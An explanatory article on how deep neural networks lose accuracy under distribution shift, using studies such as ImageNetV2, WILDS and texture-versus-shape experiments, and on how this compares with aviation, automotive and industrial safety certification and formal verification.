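# How deep neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how they compare with certified and formally verified systems

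## What do out-of-distribution, certified and formally verified mean?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose how the layers are arranged, but they don't write rules for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post. Instead, an automatic procedure called training uses examples to set the numbers inside the layers, often many millions. Engineers use these networks to read medical scans and to help drive cars. A network usually makes more errors when its inputs differ from its training examples, which matters when a car is driving in fog but its network was trained on images from clear days.

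Machines on which lives directly depend have long had to meet stricter rules than other machines. A regulator must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, and the design target is about one aircraft-destroying failure per billion flight hours. For some software, engineers have gone further and proved mathematically that the program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must do. Whether a neural network could earn the same trust is hard to determine, partly because "certified" has several meanings, and partly because no one has measured a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours for a piece of software.

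### Training and the held-out test

The common method is supervised learning. Someone collects n examples, each of which pairs an input x with its right answer y, the label. The network computes an answer h(x), and a loss function ℓ puts a number on the gap between answer and label: in the simplest case 0 for right and 1 for wrong, though developers mostly use a smoother measure so that small improvements show. Training then lowers the average loss

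(1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

by nudging every number in the network a little in the direction that reduces the average, over and over. Nothing in the procedure refers to anything but the examples.

A low average on the training examples shows little, since a large enough network can memorise them. Developers therefore hold back part of the data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the held-back part. The distribution P is the process that produced the examples, including how often it produces each kind. If the held-out examples are independent draws from P and had no role in training, the share of errors among them is an ordinary sample estimate of the network's error rate on P, like the result of an opinion poll. With 10,000 held-out pictures and a true error rate of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

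Like a poll, the test also measures only the population it samples. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) points out that developers almost always draw the held-out set at random from the same collection as the training set. If the network in use meets inputs from a different distribution Q, the held-out error is still an excellent estimate of the error under P, but the statistics behind that estimate don't apply to the error under Q.

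The textbook account of where errors come from doesn't supply one either. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries, lists three sources of error within learning itself. There may be no setting of the network's parameters that matches the true function (approximation error), the training set is only a sample (estimation error), and the training procedure may stop short of the best setting (optimisation error). A change in where the data come from is a further problem, which could affect even a network that does well on all three.

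### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution during use. The joint probability of an input x and its label y can be factored as p(x) × p(y given x) or as p(y) × p(x given y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a fruit-sorting program may learn from photographs taken in a bright shop and then work in a dim kitchen, where the correct label for an apple is still "apple". The error rate can change greatly even if the network's performance on each kind of input stays the same. Suppose the network misclassifies 2% of bright pictures and 20% of dim ones. If 5% of the test pictures are dim, the held-out error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. In a kitchen where half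 the pictures are dim, the error is 11%. If the test set had no dim pictures, the test could not have revealed the 20% error rate on them.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Influenza causes the same cough in July as in January, but far fewer coughing patients have it. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients show a certain symptom. If 30% of patients have flu in January, a patient with the symptom has about a 77% chance of having it. If only 1% have flu in July, that chance falls to about 7%. A program that learned in January to answer "flu" for patients with the symptom would be wrong most of the time it gave that answer in July.

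In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes because the meaning of the label has changed. Take a program that sorts rental adverts into "cheap" and "expensive". A flat at 900 euros a month may have been expensive twenty years ago and cheap today, even if the advert is identical. Training on more data from the earlier years would only reinforce the old answer. In practice, shifts tend to be mixtures of several types.

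An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different probability distribution than the training data. A single photograph doesn't show which distribution it came from, and whether it is OOD depends on the network's training set. A snow-covered street is unfamiliar to a network trained only on pictures from Arizona but routine for one trained on pictures from Norway. Lohn encounters this problem with Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system whose developers tested it on Indian-accented English, among other things. The training data may already have contained such accents, in which case the test was less unfamiliar than its name suggests.

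Being out-of-distribution is also a matter of degree. As a light haze thickens into dense fog, there is no point at which the pictures stop resembling the training set. Statistical measures of distance include the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far a point lies from the centre of a data set in units of the data's spread, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two whole distributions. Lohn mentions both but suspects that certifiers may have to settle for verbal grades, running from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD". With either approach, someone has to choose where out-of-distribution begins.

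### Certification, formal verification and robustness certificates

Certification is an authority's approval of a system against a safety standard. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes it as assuring society that using a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm, and says it always rests on an argument from evidence to claims about safety. The argument has to cover everything that may happen in operation, including faults in the system's own parts and problems in its surroundings. In some industries, the applicant writes out the argument as a "safety case". In others, the applicant follows a standard that lists the evidence to produce, and the argument stays mostly implicit in the deliberations of the committee that wrote the standard. Rushby warns that a standard may fit a novel system badly without anybody noticing, and that a safety case may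 be poor. For example, an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

Aviation authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so strictly speaking, a neural network on an airliner could not be certified on its own. The arrangement for cars is looser. Delseny and colleagues note that car equipment has no certification of its own; a new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms, and manufacturers adopt the main functional-safety standard voluntarily.

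Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, that a system meets a written specification. For a sorting program, the specification might require that the output be in order and contain exactly the items of the input. A proof would establish this for every possible list, whereas testing could establish it only for the lists somebody tried. The weak point is the specification, which can be incomplete. If it didn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

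Rushby distinguishes correct software, which meets its requirements, from perfect software, which meets the requirements it should have had, and he attributes most software errors to faulty requirements. In an overview of its own safety standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) cites a British study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, in which 44% had their primary cause in the specification and 15% in design and implementation. A proof can serve as evidence in a certification, but neither implies the other. An aircraft can win approval with software that engineers reviewed and tested but never proved correct, and a proved program can run in a machine that no authority has examined.

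A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output does not change within a stated region around one input. For example, it can prove that no alteration of a photograph's pixels below a certain size will change the label. Each new photograph needs its own proof. The certificate does not establish that the label is right, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog can still have a valid certificate for "dog".

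### Integrity levels and their failure rates

Safety standards assign systems an integrity level based on how much harm their failure could do. The level determines how rigorous the development must be, and engineers often tie it to a tolerable failure rate.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), matches the severity of an aircraft failure to an allowable average probability per flight hour. A catastrophic failure, one with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, 10⁻⁵ for a major one and 10⁻³ for a minor one, though applicants need not calculate anything for minor failures. The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines, so meeting them is evidence in a design's favour but may not be enough. The design must also prevent any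 single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Rushby reconstructs where the figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in total. With 10 systems per aircraft and 10 potentially catastrophic failures per system, there are 100 possible failures. If none of them is to happen in the life of the fleet, each may have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The accident record of earlier aircraft gives the same figure. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which divided among 100 failures is 10⁻⁹.

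DO-178C is the industry guideline for airborne software. It sets levels by the severity of the failure the software could cause, from Level A for catastrophic and Level B for hazardous down to Level E for no safety effect. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European regulator EASA, recognises DO-178C as an acceptable but not compulsory means of compliance.

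For road vehicles, ISO 26262 defines four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A up to D. Engineers set the level by judging how severe the injuries would be (three grades), how often the dangerous situation arises (four grades) and how well a driver could control it (three grades). Of the 36 combinations, half require no integrity level, and only the worst grade on all three factors gives D. For example, unwanted airbag deployment is rated D, and the loss of both rear lights is rated A. The hourly rates commonly attached to these levels are less firm than the aviation figures. Lohn, who gives these rates, calls them approximate, and the grading itself is qualitative.

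IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level applies to a specific safety function, such as "open this valve within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar". The IEC explains the levels by how much the function reduces risk. If a fatal accident would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, a function that makes it happen about once in 800 years cuts the risk by a factor of 80, which is SIL 1 performance.

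The standard has two scales because some safety functions rarely act. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the boundary at once a year. Engineers rate a function that acts once a year or less by its probability of failure per use, and one that acts more often or continuously by its failures per hour. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists the per-use bands. A chart from the instrument maker PR electronics gives the hourly bands used in IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries. The hourly values are ten thousand times lower than the per-use ones, which fits the once-a-year boundary. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that acts once a year and fails one time in 10,000 fails about once in 10⁸ hours.

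| Standard and level | Failures per hour | Failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level A | 10⁻⁹ or less | – |
| DO-178C, Level B | 10⁻⁷ or less | – |
| DO-178C, Level C | 10⁻⁵ or less | – |
| DO-178C, Level D | 10⁻³ or less | – |
| DO-178C, Level E | no requirement | – |
| ISO 26262, Level D | about 10⁻⁸ | – |
| ISO 26262, Levels B and C | about 10⁻⁷ | – |
| ISO 26262, Level A | about 10⁻⁶ | – |
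| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The DO-178C rows are not software error rates. DO-178C states, in a passage that Lohn quotes, that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Identical valves wear out at different times, so counting the failures gives a rate. But every copy of a program contains the same error from the start, and the error can do harm only when an input triggers it. The failure rate of software therefore depends on its inputs as much as on its code, for ordinary programs as well as neural networks.

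What DO-178C asks for is evidence of correctness, and more of it at the higher levels. Its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, set 28 objectives for Level D, 57 for Level C, 65 for Level B and 66 for Level A. Between B and A the tolerable failure rate drops a hundredfold and the list grows by one objective. Rushby calls this a conundrum: how can more evidence of correctness justify a lower rate of failure? The answer he favours, which he credits to Littlewood and other reliability theorists, goes through the probability that the software is perfect. Perfect software never fails, so

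P(failure on one use) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on one use, given imperfect).

If assessors put the chance that a program has any dangerous flaw at 1 in 1,000, and assume that a flawed program would fail once in 10,000 uses, the estimated chance of failure per use is 1 in 10 million. Further reviews and tests lower the first estimate without anyone having to observe a failure, but that estimate is a degree of belief. Comparing a network's measured error rate with 10⁻⁹ therefore means comparing a measurement with a target that certified software supports by argument.

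### Brittleness

Engineers call a system brittle if it works acceptably up to some limit and then fails suddenly rather than degrading gracefully. Critics often apply the word to neural networks. Lohn splits this criticism into two claims, that the network performs well inside some bounds and that it breaks down readily outside them, and doubts both. A network can be unreliable everywhere without being brittle, for example if it errs on one picture in eight in good weather and one in six in the rain.

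A held-out test can measure performance inside the bounds, provided somebody defines what counts as good. An error rate that is fine for sorting holiday photographs may be far too high for braking a vehicle. To test for collapse outside the bounds, a researcher can alter the inputs in controlled steps and see whether accuracy falls suddenly or gradually. The shape of that curve depends partly on the scale used to measure the change. In one of Lohn's experiments, a square patch covers more and more of each picture, with its side growing in equal steps. The hidden area grows with the square of the side, so accuracy seems to hold at first and then plunge, even if each extra bit of hidden area lowers accuracy by about the same amount. Researchers can at least choose the scale for blur or darkness with some care, but there is no agreed scale for a move to a new hospital or city.

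## How far does accuracy fall on inputs unlike the training data?

A researcher can measure the fall by taking a network with a known accuracy on held-out data and testing it again on data collected separately. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made the new data as similar to the original as they could. The original, ImageNet, is a collection of labelled photographs that served for years as the standard test of image recognition. The team built a new test set of 10,000 pictures, ImageNetV2, using photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in about the same period. They gave paid online workers much the same instructions for picking out good examples of each label.

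### A second test set for ImageNet

The networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The same exercise on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, lowered accuracy by 3 to 15 points. All these networks date from 2019 or earlier. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP, a later network trained on far more pictures, does much better on several variants of ImageNet than older networks with the same score on the original.

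Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one point. Heavy use of the old test set is also an unlikely cause. Developers had tuned their networks against it for years, which could have inflated the scores. But then the latest networks, with the most tuning behind them, should have gained least on the new pictures. Instead the accuracies lay close to a straight line,

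new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%,

so each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder for the networks.

The researchers could also shrink or eliminate the drop by choosing different pictures. For each picture they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its label. They compared three test sets, all with correct labels. On average, the networks lost 11.8 points of accuracy on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, lost 3.2 points on the set with 0.85, and gained 2.1 points on the set with 0.93.

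The team had matched ImageNetV2, the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, to the original pictures. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so its selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted it, was a noisy measurement. Flickr returns many unclear pictures, so one that seven out of ten workers accept is often a poorer picture that scored high by chance. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures, so the same score there more often belonged to a clear one. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

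Most of the drop on ImageNetV2 therefore seems to come from pictures that people also found harder to match to their labels. This makes the drop weaker evidence that networks fail on anything slightly new. Still, a careful team tried to keep the distribution fixed, missed a change in it, and saw accuracy fall by more than ten points.

### New hospitals, cameras and regions

When a network scores lower on a new data set, the new data may be unfamiliar or just harder. For example, a network trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields may do badly in North America because the fields look different. But if the American plants grew closer together, a network trained on American pictures would do badly too. To separate the two effects, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks on the new fields. The network whose training included some pictures from those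 fields scored 63.3%, and the one trained without them scored 49.6%.

WILDS is a collection of ten such tests from real applications. The table shows results for six of them, all from models trained with standard methods. The animal scores are macro F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | What is new in the test | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
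|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding wheat heads | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use by satellite, worst region | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Identifying altered genes from cell images | Batch of experiments | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Completing computer code | Software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

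The tumour result is the most worrying for safety. The network decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, so guessing would be right about half the time. Its error rate rose from 6.8% to 29.7% at a new hospital. The two scores come from different hospitals' slides, so some of the increase could be because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify. The error rate at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

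Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which the shift caused a large drop in accuracy. They also list others in which it didn't, including recognizing objects for driving in different places and classifying Yelp reviews written by different users. The table therefore shows how far accuracy can fall under a real shift, but not how often a shift lowers accuracy.

### Accuracy on a straight line

Straight lines like the one for ImageNetV2 are common. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing the architecture, adding more training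 data of the same kind or training for longer moved a model along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a linear trend on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

The lines are straightest on a stretched scale. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. They also offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Two classes of points form two round clouds in a space with d dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and it also moves their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles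 to the one that matters for the classifier, so this extra movement has little effect. The result is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If the distance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the spread stays the same, a classifier at 97.7% drops to 91.9%, and one at 84.1% drops to 75.8%. The argument needs the random direction to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can pick a direction that hurts it, and the line disappears.

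When models' accuracy on the new distribution follows a line against their accuracy on the original one, the line can be used to predict how much accuracy another model will lose. But each shift has its own line, so someone must first collect and label data from the new distribution and test several models on it.

The tissue-slide results followed no such line. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The camera-trap photos were an intermediate case. Networks first trained on ImageNet followed one line fairly well (R² of 0.88), while networks trained only on the camera-trap photos followed another loosely (R² of 0.54).

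Even simple noise can break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

### Degrading pictures in steps

The shift in inputs has to grow in steps to show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly, because scores from only two data sets can't show what happens between them. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, provides such steps by applying common corruptions, such as noise, to ImageNet pictures at several levels of severity. But Li and colleagues point out that Hendrycks and Dietterich did not analyse each level separately, and an average over the levels hides how accuracy changes from one level to the next.

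Lohn did plot the curves. He took a thousand random ImageNet pictures and degraded them in ten ways, each at ten strengths:

- three kinds of blur (Gaussian, average and motion);
- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, speckle, and "salt and pepper", which turns scattered pixels black or white);
- darkening and brightening;
- one square patch, or many small patches that hide about the same total area.

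At full strength, the Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of 10 pixels, the salt-and-pepper noise altered each pixel with a probability of 0.3, and the square patch measured 150 pixels on each side. Lohn then tested five well-known networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) on the altered images without retraining them.

The curves had different shapes. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches, a bit like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch did. The two VGG networks were comparatively robust to changes in brightness, and Inception and Xception to noise, but Inception did badly on darkened and brightened pictures. Lohn acknowledges that some of the declines were sudden, but concludes overall that accuracy falls gradually, in a way "not so starkly different from humans".

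The comparison with humans rests on little evidence. Lohn tested no people and set the range of most degradations by what he thought a person could still recognize. He chose a milder range for speckle and salt-and-pepper noise, which affected the networks more than people, so accuracy seems to fall more gradually on those curves than it would on the scale he used for the rest. He also cites an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which people did better than networks on most kinds of degradation.

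For speech, Lohn does have human figures. They come from the Deep Speech 2 paper, which compared the system's word error rate with that of people transcribing the same recordings. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, read aloud (1992 test) | 3.10% | 5.03% |
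| Wall Street Journal, read aloud (1993 test) | 4.42% | 8.08% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| LibriSpeech, other | 12.73% | 12.69% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| Commonwealth accents | 14.85% | 8.15% |
| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

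The system beat people on most of the read speech and lost to them on every accented or noisy set. Between the easiest recordings and those with real background noise, its error rate rose sevenfold, while the human rate a little more than doubled, so Lohn is generous in describing the two declines as similar in size. Lohn also calls the system's decline gradual, which is hard to support because the ten sets are not ordered by how unfamiliar they are. The noise, like the Indian accents, may not have been new to the system, because the developers had added some noise to its training recordings.

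### A steep fall between noise levels

The experiment by Li and colleagues comes much closer to the sudden failure that critics describe. They added Gaussian noise to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in ten equal steps, and trained the networks only on clean digits and digits with the lightest noise. With ordinary training, ResNet-50, one of the designs Lohn used, scored 97.4% at the fourth noise level, 84.0% at the fifth and 54.8% at the sixth. Its error rate rose sixfold between the fourth and fifth levels. A much smaller network scored 77.8%, 47.7% and 26.5% at the same three levels, where guessing would score about 10%.

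These figures are averages for the three networks, out of twenty, that did best at the fourth level, and choosing them that way may exaggerate the later drop somewhat. A different training method raised ResNet-50's scores to 92.4% at the fifth level and 76.5% at the sixth, which is still a steep fall. Li and colleagues also found that the networks that did best under mild noise often did worse than others under strong noise. They saw the same pattern in a more realistic test that imitated photographs taken in poor light. A developer who can test only mild conditions may therefore pick the wrong network for severe ones.

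The smooth curves and the steep ones are compatible. On any one picture, the network's answer is either right or wrong, so it can't get gradually less correct. The average over a thousand pictures declines smoothly if the pictures fail at different strengths, and steeply if they fail at about the same strength. A model that Recht and colleagues use to explain their straight line puts this into numbers. Suppose that a network has skill s and that the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

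accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If all the pictures are equally hard (σ = 0), adding 2 units of difficulty takes a network from 97.7% to 50%. If difficulty varies widely (σ = 3), adding the same 2 units takes a network from 97.7% to about 91%.

This could explain much of the disagreement. ImageNet photographs range from a dog that fills the frame to a small object in a cluttered room, while MNIST digits look much alike. If this explanation is right, Lohn's slopes are gentle partly because his pictures are varied. Images from a fixed camera pointed at one stretch of road lack that variety, so a network's accuracy on them could drop steeply as fog thickens, even if its average over many kinds of scene declines slowly.

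Blur and noise are also doubtful stand-ins for the changes a network encounters in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that ImageNet networks' robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of their robustness to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Snow and darkness occur on real roads, so experiments like Lohn's are still useful for those conditions, but they give little idea of what will happen when a hospital uses a different stain on its tissue slides.

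### Failures inside a good average

A high average accuracy can hide a failure on a particular group. On the WILDS task of recognising toxic internet comments, a standard network was right on 92.2% of comments overall, but on only 56.0% in the worst group. Koh and colleagues defined the groups using the demographic identities mentioned in the comments. The training data included comments from the worst group, but they were a minority. On the satellite images, accuracy was about 55% for the Americas and 33% for Africa.

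The straight-line relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs can hide failures in the same way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line sometimes results from averaging over very different examples. Using a search method called OODSelect, they found groups of examples in the shifted test sets of several widely used benchmarks for which the relation does not hold. A search for exceptions will find some in any noisy data, so the argument depends on whether the examples in a group have something in common, and Salaudeen and colleagues report that they do.

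*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, describes an MIT team's tests of diagnostic models for chest X-rays at two hospitals. Some of the models that did best at the first hospital did worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, even though their average there was high. These were research tests, and "worst" is a ranking, not an error rate. Averages can still mislead a hospital choosing between models. For example, a model that is 2 percentage points less accurate than its rivals on 75% of patients and 8 points more accurate on the rest would come out half a point ahead on average.

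## Do networks learn surface correlations instead of the intended concept?

One explanation for the drop in accuracy at new hospitals and camera sites is that the network never learned the intended concept. A network trained to recognise cows may respond mainly to grass, because most cows in its training pictures stand on grass. Grass is a surface correlation because it predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make the label right. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses surface correlations, works on standard tests and fails when the correlations change. An ordinary held-out test can't expose the cow shortcut, because most cows in the held-out pictures stand on grass too.

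### Filtering pictures by frequency

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tried to measure how much convolutional neural networks (CNNs) depend on such regularities. CNNs, the standard design for images at the time, apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. Jo and Bengio doubted that CNNs learn what objects are because of adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet a network labels them wrongly. They suspected that CNNs still do well on held-out pictures because those pictures share many superficial cues with the training set.

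To test this, they had to change the statistics of the pictures while keeping the objects recognisable. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves add sharp edges and fine grain. In natural photographs, the power at frequency w is roughly proportional to 1/|w|^(2−η), where η is a small number that depends on the kind of picture. Since most of the power is in the low and middle frequencies, deleting many of the other waves leaves the object visible. The filtering had three steps:

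1. Convert each colour channel of a 32 × 32 picture into a 32 × 32 table of waves, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.
2. Set some entries in the table to zero. The low-frequency filter keeps only entries within a fixed distance of the centre. The random filter deletes each entry with a probability of 10%, using one pattern of deletions for all the pictures.
3. Convert the table back into a picture.

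For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the low-frequency filter had a radius of 11, which kept about 37% of the entries. For SVHN, which contains digits from photographs of house numbers, the radius was 4.25, which kept about 6%. Jo and Bengio trained networks on each version of the images and tested them on every version. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between the network's lowest and highest error rates, in percentage points.

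| Training pictures | Tested on originals | Tested on low-frequency | Tested on randomly filtered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 |
| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.88 |

Depth made little difference. A 92-layer network had a gap of 20.21 points after training on the originals and 28.27 points after training on randomly filtered pictures. On SVHN the largest gap was 7.89 points at both depths.

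Low-frequency pictures aren't much harder in themselves, since the network trained on them got only 7.07% of them wrong. The network trained on the originals had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher on the same pictures, because its training pictures didn't match the test pictures. It's less clear how well people would have done, because Jo and Bengio judged the filtered objects recognisable by looking at sample pictures and didn't measure anyone's accuracy.

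They concluded that networks tend to learn surface regularities "as opposed to" higher-level abstractions. That claim is stronger than their results support. The network trained on the original pictures still labelled 77% of the low-frequency pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so much of what it had learned carried over to pictures with different statistics.

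When the training set included all three versions, the gap almost disappeared, and the error rate on the originals barely changed. The same network design can therefore handle all three versions, but this doesn't show that the network had learned what a dog or a lorry is, because none of the test pictures had unfamiliar statistics any more. Jo and Bengio suspected that the network had gained only superficial robustness and that another kind of filter might open a new gap, but they didn't try one.

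Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, ran a test of this kind on handwritten digits. They trained on pictures in two of the three versions and tested on pictures in the third. In a harder variant, the digits 0 to 4 had one filter pattern and the digits 5 to 9 had the other, so the pattern narrowed down the answer. The training method they designed, which removes texture information from what the network uses to decide, had a clear advantage in the hardest case. This suggests that ordinary training on two kinds of statistics doesn't fully prepare a network for a third.

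The method also slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary digits, because the texture measurements contained some information about the digits. In a separate check on four sets of digits, a simple classifier that used only these measurements was right 14% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Texture or shape?

For photographs of objects, the most discussed surface cue is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. Texture and shape suggested different answers in these pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Four networks trained on ImageNet labelled the same pictures. All four had correctly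 labelled the original shape and texture pictures used to make them.

The bias score excludes the substantial share of answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the remaining answers, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Networks can label many ImageNet pictures correctly by relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that combine evidence from small patches but can't use their arrangement. A BagNet with patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the BagNet scored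 10.0% and a ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. Training on the repainted pictures also raised the ResNet-50's shape score on the pictures with conflicting cues from 22% to 81%. Since the network's design hadn't changed, its preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the mixed pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it took up more area than the shape because it covered the background as well as the object. They add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased people's answers towards shape.

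Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed away texture with a filter that largely preserves edges, and they removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

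| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
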